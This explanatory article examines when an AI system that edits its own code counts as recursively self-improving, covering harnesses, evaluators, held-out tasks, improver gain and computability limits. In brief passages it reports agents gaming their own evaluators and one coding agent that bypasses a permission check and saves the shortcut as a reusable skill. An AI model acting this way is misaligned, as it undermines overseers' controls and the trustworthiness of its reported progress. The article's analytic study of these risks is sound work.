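# When an AI system that rewrites its own code counts as recursively self-improving

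## The parts of an improvement loop

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes changes that raise its performance, and the changes it keeps also make it better at finding the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963, long before any system could attempt it, and then turned the talks into a paper. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough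 to tell us how to keep it under control".

This argument doesn't require a program to edit its own code. One machine designs another, and the second could be a separate object that people build. Good considered a machine that changes itself in his reply to a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He wrote that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The argument also includes no rate of improvement. A machine that can design a better machine might find each further step harder than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky later treated the same paragraph as a question about growth rates.

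Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on advanced AI, tied the idea to a program rewriting itself. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build better hardware itself. Forecasters care whether such a loop has started because each improvement might lead to others, so that effects need not be proportional to causes, as Yudkowsky (2002) put it in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

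### The coding agent

Current experiments are much more modest than a seed AI, and a coding agent is the easiest example to break into parts. A coding agent receives a description of a software bug, reads the program, runs commands and returns a patch, which is an edit meant to fix the bug. It consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists what a harness may contain: standing instructions to the model, definitions of the tools it may use, stores of memory, libraries of skills, and rules for when to stop. The model takes in text and produces more text. The harness supplies the input, runs the commands in the model's replies and ends the attempt.

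Changing the harness means editing files, and a person can read and undo those edits. The agent can often make them too, with the same tools it uses on other people's bugs. Changing the weights means training the model further, and nobody can read the resulting numbers the way a programmer reads a changed line of code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as training a model and then leaving its weights alone once it is in use. An agent whose weights are fixed can still get better, because the same model may fix more bugs inside a better harness.

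### One round on 100 bugs

Suppose the agent tries to fix 100 bugs and succeeds with 40. Each bug comes with a set of tests, small programs that should fail on the broken software and pass on the repaired software. The numbers in this example are invented.

The round begins with the improver, the part of the loop that proposes changes. It reads the records of the 60 failures and finds that in many of them the agent submitted its patch without running the software first. It proposes adding a rule to the harness that the agent must run the existing tests before submitting and try again if they fail. The improver could be a separate program, a person, the agent's own language model with a different prompt, or some mixture of these. If the agent made the edit, it has modified itself, but it may not have improved itself, since the new rule might waste time and lower the score.

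The evaluator then applies a standard to the proposed change, here "fix more bugs". It runs the changed agent on the same 100 bugs and counts the patches that pass their tests. In this example, 46 pass.

That count involves two kinds of checking. The tests check whether a patch repairs a piece of software, and the count is then used to decide whether the changed agent should replace the old one. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes how patches are checked: a model suggests a patch, a controller runs the permitted checks and returns feedback, and a final rule accepts or rejects the patch. A patch that passes may still be wrong in ways the tests do not cover. Weak tests also make the count less reliable, because a change that makes the agent better at getting bad patches past them will raise the score just as a real improvement would.

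Tests are one kind of evaluator. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for evaluators with some guarantee of soundness, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, and call the others "judges". A language model that grades another model's work is a judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, cites findings that the order and length of the answers affect such judges' scores, and that the scores are biased toward the judge's own output.

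The next step is selection. An improver usually produces more than one candidate, so suppose three score 46, 41 and 38. The simplest rule picks the highest scorer if it beats the old version's 40. Other rules are looser. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, keeps an archive of past versions. It chooses the next parent by performance and by how many descendants each version already has, according to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of self-building agents.

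Retention is the last step in a round. The loop saves the selected version and starts the next round from it, so the next improver works on an agent that already runs its tests. Many useful changes are never retained. For example, a model may reread its draft answer and correct it, but Chen and colleagues note that such corrections vanish when the task ends, whereas changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. The drawback of retention is that later versions inherit faults as well as strengths.

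Real systems may divide the round differently. *Recursa* (2026) describes a system that repeats four steps: solve, diagnose, edit and validate. It first runs one solver per training task in parallel, all using the current instructions and skills. The improver's work is split into diagnosing the failures and editing the instructions, and the evaluator's work is validation. In the paper's notation, K⁽ᵗ⁾ is the set of components that exist after round t, and retention means starting round t + 1 from K⁽ᵗ⁾ instead of K⁽⁰⁾. The system also stores reflections on earlier rounds in memory, which can guide later edits.

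### Frozen parts

A frozen part is one that the loop cannot change. In the example, the loop can edit the harness but not the model's weights, the 100 bugs, their tests or the rule for picking a winner. Authors often call a system "self-improving" without listing its frozen parts in the same sentence, so a reader has to look for them elsewhere.

The lists differ a good deal. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, presents several side by side. SICA, a coding agent by Robeyns and colleagues, edits its own code, prompts and tools over 15 rounds, but the rule that selects from its archive is fixed. In Agent Plasticity, an experiment by Singh and colleagues with chess, Go, Hex and the computer game NetHack, later agents inherit tools, skills and notes from earlier ones. The weights and the procedure for making improvements stay fixed.

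The parts of itself that a system keeps fixed limit what it can become. Lu shows this with exact counts in a toy setting that has no language model. A search program has to repair a small logic program made of seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. If it can edit all seven gates, it can produce 3⁷ = 2,187 different programs. If the three gates nearest the output are frozen, it can produce only 3⁴ = 81, and no search method can reach a target outside those 81.

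The same experiment shows how much a better search can do within fixed limits. With all seven gates open, trying candidates one after another took 1,094 checks on average to find the right program. The average fell to 10.42 when the checker also returned an input on which the failed candidate went wrong, and the search skipped every candidate that repeated the mistake. The count leaves out the work of skipping, so the saving in computer time is smaller than it looks. Both searches could reach the same 2,187 programs. A rise in the coding agent's score from 40 to 46 therefore has at least two possible explanations, which can't be told apart from the score alone. The agent may have become quicker at finding patches that were always within its reach, or somebody may have given it a permission or a tool that it lacked before.

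Freezing the evaluator keeps scores comparable between rounds. If the loop could rewrite the tests, a rise from 40 to 46 might reflect a better agent or easier tests.

### Benchmarks and held-out tasks

The 100 bugs, with their tests and the rule for counting, form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method for comparing systems or versions of one system. When a loop uses a benchmark score to choose its changes, that score is a development score, and it tends to overstate how well the chosen version performs.

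One cause of false gains is luck, because language-model agents do not behave identically on every run. If each version has a 40 per cent chance of fixing each of 100 bugs, scores will scatter around 40 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. If the improver then proposes 20 changes that do nothing, the best of the 20 will score about 49 on average. A loop that keeps the top scorer will record a gain of about nine bugs from changes with no effect, and the gain will disappear when somebody runs the winner again.

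The other cause is overfitting to the test bugs, which rerunning the same bugs does not reveal. If 30 of the 100 bugs involve the same library, adding a paragraph about that library to the agent's instructions will raise the score on every run but will do little for bugs elsewhere.

Held-out tasks deal with both. These are additional tasks, perhaps another 100 bugs from other projects, that the loop never sees and that nobody uses to choose between versions. The second condition is harder to keep. If a research team checks the held-out score after every round and goes back to whichever version did best, it has turned its held-out tasks into development tasks, even if the agent never read any of them. The gap between development and held-out scores can matter in practice. *Dalek* cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which the gains from automatic changes to a harness carried over only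 weakly to held-out tasks. At equal budgets, these changes did not consistently beat giving an unchanged system more computation per task.

Testing an agent on new tasks does not make up for a bad evaluator. If the new bugs come with tests as weak as the old ones, an agent that has learned to satisfy weak tests will do well on both sets. An audit therefore needs both held-out tasks and a grader that does not share the evaluator's errors, such as an engineer who reads the patches.

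### Who controls the loop

Chen and colleagues sort improvement loops by who validates the improvement. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. In the third, the fully closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Chen and colleagues place nearly all of the work they surveyed in the second group.

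That sorting is useful, but "validates" covers several jobs that different parties can do. In the bug example, people decided that fixing more bugs was the goal and chose which bugs to count. A program did the counting, and one line of code kept the highest score. Another team could let a language model write the tests, have a program run them, and require an engineer to approve each new version before the next round starts from it. So it is better to ask of every system who sets the standard, who applies it, and who decides what is kept.

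The *Seed AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, describes a system that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". In Yudkowsky's 2002 account, people would still set the standard for improvement early on, even where the AI wrote the code. He expected programmers to dominate the early stages of development, and a young seed AI to begin by rewriting small parts of itself, using clear measures of performance that the programmers supplied.

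## Why rewriting code is not the same as improving

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, prompts, memory or weights, whether or not the change helps. Self-improvement is self-modification, or the making of a successor, that raises performance by a stated standard. Any system that rewrites itself therefore needs a measure of performance like the ones Yudkowsky expected programmers to supply, to determine whether a rewrite helped.

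Definitions of "self-modification" vary. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the term for changes that bring no improvement, such as edits that disguise a program. A broader definition, which covers any change a system makes to its own code, has a practical advantage, since an observer can often see that a system has edited itself long before anyone knows whether the edit improved it.

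### Better by which standard

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) defines a system's performance as P(s, b, D, E), its average score in state s, with budget b and outside support E (such as a teacher), on tasks drawn from a distribution D. A system that changes its state from s to s′ has improved if P(s′, b, D, E) > P(s, b, D, E). The budget, tasks and support must be the same on both sides, so a system that scores higher because its owner doubled its budget does not meet the condition.

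The same change can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose the coding agent's new rule about running tests raises the number of bugs it fixes in 100 attempts from 40 to 46, but also raises the cost of each attempt from $1 to $1.50. Each fix then costs $3.26 instead of $2.50. According to *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022), an improved program may be one with fewer bugs, a shorter running time or a lower energy bill, depending on what its user wants.

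It is harder to show that a new version is better overall when a system does many kinds of work because, as Yampolskiy points out, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Some measures of performance also have an upper limit. Checkers, for example, has a known optimal solution, so a program that already plays perfectly cannot improve its results by changing itself.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that anyone can write down a standard for the deepest discoveries. Present AI systems improve relative to objectives that people supply, and he asks what objective would have led to calculus, the theory of evolution or quantum mechanics. He expects people to keep supplying the new ideas. The lack of such a standard would be a real difficulty for a self-improvement loop that needs one in advance. But scientists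 often recognise a good theory by what it predicts and explains once somebody has proposed it, so having no written standard may make evaluation hard to automate without making improvement impossible.

### The argument from editable code

It is tempting to think that a system with full access to its own code must be able to improve. The argument runs:

1. A system's abilities depend on its code.
2. The system can change any part of its code.
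3. Therefore the system can raise its abilities.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Anyone with a keyboard can type the characters in a proof of an unsolved conjecture, but that doesn't mean they can find the proof. The argument also needs the premise that the system can find a change that helps and recognise that it does.

A coding agent's abilities depend on its model's weights as well as its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its agent code but leaves its language models' weights unchanged. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, updated its weights within what Klainerman notes was a fixed learning framework designed by people.

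A system can also gain ability from something outside it. Lu describes an agent that only forwards each question to an external source and returns the answer. If the agent is connected to a more powerful source, it can answer questions it could not answer before, though its code is the same. More memory or a faster processor will also improve almost any system, as Yampolskiy observes, without making it better at improving itself.

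One could defend the premise by counting weights and stored data as code, but useful edits would then be much harder to make, because they would involve billions of numbers whose separate effects nobody can interpret. The system still could not edit the processor it runs on or information it has not yet collected.

Even a system that can edit everything that matters must find a good edit among many bad ones. In Lu's seven-gate experiment, blind search had to check about half of the possible programs on average. With 15 gates, which is still far fewer choices than a real source file offers, there would be 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 possible programs, and blind search would take about 7.2 million checks.

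A language model can narrow the search, but using one does not guarantee a good edit. Brownlee et al. (2023), in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, had a language model propose edits to Java code and then ran the code's tests. With the simplest prompt, no edits passed, often because the model's reply was not valid code. More detailed prompts produced many edits that passed, but the best saved only 395 milliseconds of running time. Models have since become much better at programming, so the failure rate is out of date. The comparison between prompts is still relevant because the model had the same permission to edit each time and only the instructions differed.

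EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, had unusually wide freedom to edit itself. It used rules of thumb, called heuristics, such as "investigate extreme cases", and could rewrite both these rules and the rules for rewriting them. It became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having played a person. But its changes led to too few further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat pruned its heuristics himself. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, blames its search method, because its edits came from blind variation or simple rules, and neither finds good edits quickly. Lenat's own explanation led him to Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of knowledge. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had not shown why that explanation was wrong.

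To find a good edit, a system must also be able to recognise one. In a small experiment by Lu, a learner asked a teacher yes-or-no questions until it had worked out a hidden rule with 12 unknown bits. An editable list set the order of the questions, and a good order let the learner answer common inputs with certainty early on. In each episode, the improver tried 64 random edits to the list and kept those that scored higher on a sample of inputs. At first, the share of inputs the learner could answer with certainty, averaged over the course of questioning, was exactly the same as with an unedited list.

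After Lu changed which inputs were common, the edits began to help. The edited list reached an average share of 0.497, against 0.094 for the unedited one. A standard method that chose each question afresh from the current sample did better still, at 0.532, and looked at sample inputs 768 times per episode instead of 49,920. So the higher sample score reflected a real improvement only after the change, and even then self-editing was an inefficient way to get it.

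### A virus, a random editor, a compiler and a successor

Some computer viruses rewrite their own code whenever they copy themselves, so that a scanner looking for a known stretch of code will miss the new copy. As Yampolskiy explains, this changes how the code looks but not the underlying algorithm. Every copy does the same damage in the same way. A new copy may be better at evading a scanner that detects only the old ones, but it is no better than its parent at producing copies that are hard to detect, and its advantage lasts only until the scanner can detect it too.

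A program that edits itself at random usually makes itself worse. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs and reran the tests. On average, 36.8 per cent of the edits left the test results unchanged, and the rest broke something. The researchers edited the programs from outside, but a program that made the same edits to its own file would end up with the same code. If each edit had an independent 36.8 per cent chance of passing the tests, only about one program in 22,000 would survive ten unchecked edits.

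The share of code edits that are harmless depends heavily on the software. *Investigating the Evolvability of Web Page Load Time* (2018) cites figures from 30 per cent for small Java programs to 89 per cent for larger C++ ones. But a harmless edit does not necessarily improve the program. For example, Schulte and colleagues show that swapping two steps in a sorting routine changes the order of its work but produces the same sorted list.

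Occasionally a harmless edit does help. The same researchers planted a bug in each of 11 programs, held back a test for it, and generated populations of 5,000 variants that passed the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed the held-back test. Random editing had produced a repair, but nobody could have identified it without that test. Genetic improvement, a method that combines automatic edits with a measure of success, depends on this kind of selection. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* cites a case in which the method produced a version of Bowtie2, a DNA-sequencing program, that ran 70 times faster on average.

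A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a machine can run. An optimising compiler also makes those instructions faster, but it must not change what the program does. *Code Improvement*, a set of course notes from Loyola Marymount University, uses the term "improvement" rather than "optimisation" because no general method can find the best version of every program.

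Yudkowsky asked what happens when an optimizing compiler compiles itself. The first pass produces a faster compiler, but it follows the same logic as the old one, so when it compiles the same source code it produces an exact copy of itself. The second pass therefore rewrites the whole program without making it any faster. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky compares the compiler to a person who buys one bond and spends the interest every year, so that their income rises once and then stays level.

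People who build real compilers rely on this result. The installation guide for GCC, a widely used set of compilers, recommends a build in which GCC compiles itself in three stages, partly because the finished compiler may run faster. The build then compares the second and third stages, which should match. An older GCC guide warns that any difference normally means the compiler has compiled itself incorrectly.

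Yudkowsky did see an exception in a compiler that searches for optimisations until its time runs out. A version 20 per cent faster will search 20 per cent further and may find a few more optimisations. If gains are proportional to search, which he calls unrealistic, the next version will be 24 per cent faster than the original and the one after that 24.8 per cent faster. The total gain g approaches 25 per cent, the solution to g = 0.2 × (1 + g). This compiler becomes slightly better at improving itself, the property called improver gain, but each extra gain is a fifth of the one before.

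The last case is an agent that never edits itself. Suppose the coding agent can read its own folder but not change it, and writes a new agent in an empty folder. The new agent fixes 46 of the 100 bugs, and the old one still fixes 40. If the old agent had instead made the same changes to its own files and restarted, the resulting files would have been identical, and the only difference would be that the old version no longer existed.

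The definition of self-improvement includes making a successor, because whether a system modifies itself or builds a new one makes no important difference to improvement. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about systems that keep rewriting themselves. Such a system may eventually replace most of its code, making it unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests describing it as a system that tries to build a different system, better at achieving the same goals.

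A successor can also be worse than the system that designed it. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought there was a critical size for machines that build other machines. Below that size the process degenerates, so a machine could keep designing successors without improving anything. Above it, each machine can produce others that are more complex and more capable than itself.

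### What self-revision cannot compute

Lu proves that a system cannot escape a basic limit on computation by rewriting its own rules for improvement. The limit comes from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

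Theorists extend this result with an oracle, an imaginary source that correctly answers every question of one fixed kind. A program that can consult an oracle A may solve problems that no ordinary program can, perhaps including the ordinary halting problem. But programs that consult A have their own halting problem, which Lu writes as A′, and by the same argument none of them can solve it.

Lu then defines an "effective revision system". It starts from a finite state s₀ and repeatedly applies a rule, sₜ₊₁ = Tᴬ(sₜ), that a program with access to A can carry out. The state contains everything that can change, including the solver, harness, memory, training code, evaluator and improver. A step may rewrite any of these, and the number of steps has no fixed limit.

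The proof works by simulation. A single program with access to A can store the current state as data and apply the rule repeatedly. When the improver rewrites itself, the simulating program runs the new improver without changing its own code. If the revision process always stops with the right answer to some yes-or-no problem, the simulating program solves that problem too. No fixed program with access to A can solve A′, so no self-revising process with the same access can either.

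The mathematics is mostly old, and Lu credits the simulation and halting results to Turing and later theorists. Lu's contribution is to apply them to agents that can change their own evaluators and improvers. The result rules out one kind of escape, but it leaves almost every practical question open because it doesn't account for time. A problem counts as solvable even if a program would take a billion years to solve it, so a system that cut that time to a second would improve enormously without changing what counts as solvable.

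Lu gives the example of an agent that solves problems slowly and stores the answers. As the store grows, the agent can answer more and more questions quickly, and this can continue without end, but it never solves a problem that was beyond it in principle. The coding agent's 100 bugs are a simpler case. If a correct patch exists for each bug, a program that merely stored those patches would fix them all, so an agent could go from fixing 40 bugs to fixing all 100 without coming near the theorem's limit.

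The limit also moves if the system gains a new source of information. With access to a second oracle E, it can solve any problem solvable with A and E together. A fixed file of training data may be useful in practice, but it does not move the limit, because a programmer could have written the whole file into the original program.

An agent can also eventually reach the correct answer to the halting problem for any program, though it can't always certify that answer. It guesses "runs forever", starts the program, and changes the guess to "stops" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once, but while it remains "runs forever", the agent has no general way to know whether it is final.

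The theorem also does not give people an advantage over machines, since it does not show that people can solve arbitrary halting problems. Lu explicitly allows for an agent that designs its own successors and keeps getting better at designing them, within the same limit. The theorem does not address how quickly such an agent could improve or how far it could get with realistic computing power.

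## What makes self-improvement recursive

An agent is recursively self-improving if it keeps getting better at designing its successors, but many people use the term more loosely. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies apply it whenever AI contributes to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next.

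A system can fit either usage without becoming better at improving itself. A coding assistant may help people build the next model without making the one after that any easier to build. In a fully autonomous loop, the tenth improvement may be no easier to find than the first.

### Four kinds of change

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* sorts the changes that a loop can make by what they alter. In the coding agent they would look like this:

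- A task-local correction changes one answer. The agent rereads its patch for a bug, notices a missing check and adds it.
- A persistent change alters something that the agent keeps, such as its instructions, memory or weights. The rule about running tests before submitting is one.
- A structural change alters the improver. Where the improver used to read failed attempts one at a time, it now groups them by cause before it proposes anything.
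- A criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. The loop might begin to count a patch only if the repaired program also runs quickly.

If a coding agent is its own improver, a new rule in its harness may alter both how it fixes bugs and how it edits itself. Niu and colleagues therefore define recursion by whether a retained change alters how the system produces its next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets that test because each agent it keeps can then edit its own code. MetaSkill-Evolve, another system they describe, updates its task skills and its improvement process separately. It frequently changes its skills for particular tasks and more slowly changes a "meta-skill" that controls the improvement process.

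### Structural and effective recursion

Recursion is structural when a later round inherits a revision that controls how that round works. It is effective when the revision also yields better successors under comparable budgets. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, similarly distinguishes inheriting a revised process from verifying that the improver has become better. An observer can establish structural recursion by reading the code and logs, but needs an experiment to establish effective recursion, because the logs do not show what the old procedure would have achieved.

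*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that Duan and colleagues released in September 2026 without peer review, ranks systems on a five-level scale that rises toward systems able to improve how they improve themselves. *Could AI ever build itself?*, a Live Science article about the paper, describes an earlier experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds trying to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters. The system tested training techniques and used the results to change its approach to later experiments, which is structural recursion. The model's benchmark performance rose modestly, but that alone can't establish effective recursion, because four rounds of the original approach might have done as well.

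Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that self-improving computer systems are decades old. His examples, evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, both refine a system's performance in response to feedback. They are good examples of self-improvement, but in their basic form the refining procedure stays the same, so they lack even structural recursion. Bentley also argued that a system cannot improve recursively unless it can enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Lacking those abilities may well limit how far a system can improve, but it doesn't prevent a smaller system from becoming better at improving, say, its own harness.

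### Five conditions

A loop can reach effective recursion by luck, but it has to meet several conditions to do so reliably. Its scores can go up even while it fails any one of them.

Self-improvement is recursive only if the change is inherited. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other saves it as a skill, receives a high score and uses it again in later work, and a model trained on records of that work may learn the shortcut too. Only the second agent passes anything on, in this case something unsafe. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* also requires evidence that the successor uses the saved change, so a note in a file that the next version never opens would not count.

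An AI system can make a lasting change to itself without changing its improver, the procedure that produces such changes. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. An expert can demonstrate the right recovery motion, and training can add it to the program that controls the arm. The robot is then better at grasping, but the procedure that chooses what to practise and turns practice into updates has not changed. That procedure could keep producing better robots indefinitely without the improvement being recursive. The improver would change if, for example, the robot used its record of which repairs had worked to choose its next repair differently. The paper gives the example of a robot that detects it has too little experience of objects slipping, changes how it gathers practice data, and uses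 the new method in later training.

Luo and colleagues add the stricter requirement that the improver use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. By that standard, a system whose engineers upgrade its improver every month is not recursive if the improver contributes nothing to the upgrades, however good they are. A looser definition would count the engineers as part of the system.

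The evaluator also has to measure the ability that is supposed to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task. An improver that learns from such results gets better at satisfying the evaluator. The danger is greatest when one model acts as agent, optimiser and evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) attributes it to the assumptions these roles share, which can lead the loop to reinforce its own errors. The researchers had several copies of the model work together and trained the model on their combined gains. This gave useful feedback, but they left making the gains come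 faster in each cycle to future work.

Even a sound evaluator gives noisy scores, so a change can score well by luck. Suppose a loop has a 5 per cent chance in each round of keeping a change that does nothing or does harm. Over 20 rounds, the chance that it keeps at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To reduce this risk, Lu limits the chance of error over the whole run and compares the old and new versions in pairs on fresh tasks. How often such errors occur depends on the selection method. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, up to 20.7 per cent of promotions by existing methods were false, compared with none under the researchers' own method, REUSE.

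### Improver gain

The remaining condition is that the later improver does better than the earlier one from the same start. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. "Expected" means the average over many runs, and an audit should measure the gain. If I₁ is the earlier improver and I₂ the later one, there is improver gain from s when

g(s, I₂) > g(s, I₁).

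Two improvers have to be compared on the same starting system because improvement usually gets harder. Suppose I₁ takes the coding agent from fixing 40 bugs to fixing 46, and I₂ then takes it from 46 to 51, where each score is an average over many runs on held-out bugs. The gain has fallen from six to five, but I₂ may still be the better improver because the remaining bugs may be harder. A swap test compares the two by giving the 46-bug agent back to I₁. If I₁ raises its score only to 49, then g(s, I₂) = 5 and g(s, I₁) = 3, so the later improver is better. If I₁ raises it to 52, the later improver is worse.

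The inequality also holds if I₁ lowers the score by three and I₂ lowers it by one. That isn't self-improvement, so g(s, I₂) must be above zero as well. The inequality can also hold for one starting system and fail for another. For example, an improver that has learned to fix faults in Python agents may not help an agent written in another language.

A system can let its improver rewrite itself and still fail this condition. STOP, by Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a program that uses a language model to optimise other programs, and then gives that program its own code to optimise. The language model's weights stay fixed. The structure is recursive whichever model is used, but according to *Dalek*, mean performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

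### When gains compound

Improver gain does not guarantee that progress speeds up. In the bug example, the later improver was better, but the agent gained less in the second round than in the first. Progress over many rounds depends on the ratio of each gain to the one before.

If that ratio is a constant r and the first gain is 1, the next two gains are r and r², and the total after n rounds is 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹. The table gives the total as a multiple of the first gain.

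| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

If each round's gain is 0.8 times the previous one (r = 0.8), the total approaches but never exceeds five times the first gain. Every round still helps, but all the rounds after the tenth together add only about half as much as the first. The same calculation applies to Yudkowsky's example of a compiler that searches for its own optimisations, with r = 0.2. With r = 1, the system improves at a steady rate for as long as the loop runs. With r = 1.1, the gains grow, and the fiftieth is more than 100 times the first.

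The three cases look much more alike early on. If the coding agent starts out fixing 40 bugs and gains six in the first round, then after five rounds it will fix 70 bugs with r = 1 and about 77 with r = 1.1. Luck could easily produce a difference of that size between two runs on 100 bugs. A longer experiment would not help much, because the agent reaches the maximum score of 100 in the tenth round with r = 1 and in the eighth with r = 1.1. A loop whose score has a maximum can't show growing gains for long, even if its ability to improve itself is still rising.

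Gains can also grow for reasons outside the improver. If a laboratory doubles the loop's budget every round, r may exceed 1 even if the improver never changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* therefore sets a higher bar for claims of compounding. It requires repeated swap tests in which the improver gain itself grows over a stated number of rounds, along with the total cost.

### Recursive criticality

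A constant r is a convenient assumption, and the simple sum also leaves out everything that people contribute. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a whole research organisation, including its people and computers. The model's central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R_AI = χa / σ.

Here *a* measures how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if there were no obstacles. TheQuantity χ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that effect that remains after the development process. Slow reviews, failed tests and a shortage of computers for experiments reduce χ. The last term, σ, measures how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises.

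If a laboratory's AI gets a small, unplanned boost in research ability, the boost leads to larger boosts in later development cycles when R_AI is above 1 and fades when R_AI is below 1. This threshold resembles r = 1, but progress can continue below it because ordinary research goes on whether or not the boost survives. The threshold also does not correspond to a particular level of AI ability. For example, with invented values of a = 4, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2.5, R_AI is 0.8. If the laboratory then reorganises its reviews and raises χ to 0.75, R_AI becomes 1.2 with the same AI.

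More staff or more computers will make research faster, but in the simplest version of the model they leave R_AI unchanged, because the laboratory also reaches the harder problems sooner. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that R_AI exceeds 1. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a tentative estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI assistance caused 80 per cent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, but even this is poor evidence that R_AI exceeds 1. Slow progress is also poor evidence that it does not, because a laboratory where R_AI has only just passed 1 will look much as it did before.

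The time needed to build each successor limits the speed of amplification. If τ is the delay before an improvement increases research ability, a boost cannot grow faster than ln(R_AI)/τ, however much research the laboratory does in parallel. With R_AI = 1.5 and a delay of one year, the boost takes at least 1.7 years to double.

Amplification can also end without anyone intervening. In Burtsev's reference scenario, ability x runs from 0 to an effective limit of 1, and σ = 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, another invented figure, R_AI starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when x reaches 1/3, and is 0.75 when x reaches 1/2. A new scientific method could move the limit and restart amplification.

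Several laboratories can cross the threshold of 1 together even if none would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published papers and shared software. Their combined number is 1.1. An investigator who studied either laboratory in isolation would find only 0.6 and wrongly conclude that the two were below the threshold.

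All of this depends on quantities that are very hard to measure. Burtsev presents the scenarios to show how the model behaves, not as forecasts, and notes that existing tests of AI research skills do not yet measure how much improving those skills raises the productivity of later AI development.

### Recursive gain

According to Google DeepMind researcher Sunehag in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), recursive gain occurs when a system contributes to a successor that needs less work for a comparable improvement, or that gets a larger improvement from the same resources and information. Sunehag counts the process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue as each system helps build the next.

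For self-improvement to be recursive, the changes a system makes to itself must make further improvement easier. For example, some chess engines consult an endgame table, which stores the results of positions with few pieces left. Building a table makes the engine play better, whereas writing a more efficient program for building tables reduces the work of improving the engine.

Recursive gain and improver gain can differ. A swap test measures improver gain by giving both improvers the same starting system. Recursive gain is measured along the actual sequence of systems, so it also depends on how hard the next improvement is. In the bug example, the later improver did better from the same start, but in the actual sequence it fixed five bugs after the earlier one had fixed six. Whether that counts as recursive gain depends on whether fixing five hard bugs is "comparable" to fixing six easier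 ones, which a score that counts every bug equally can't show.

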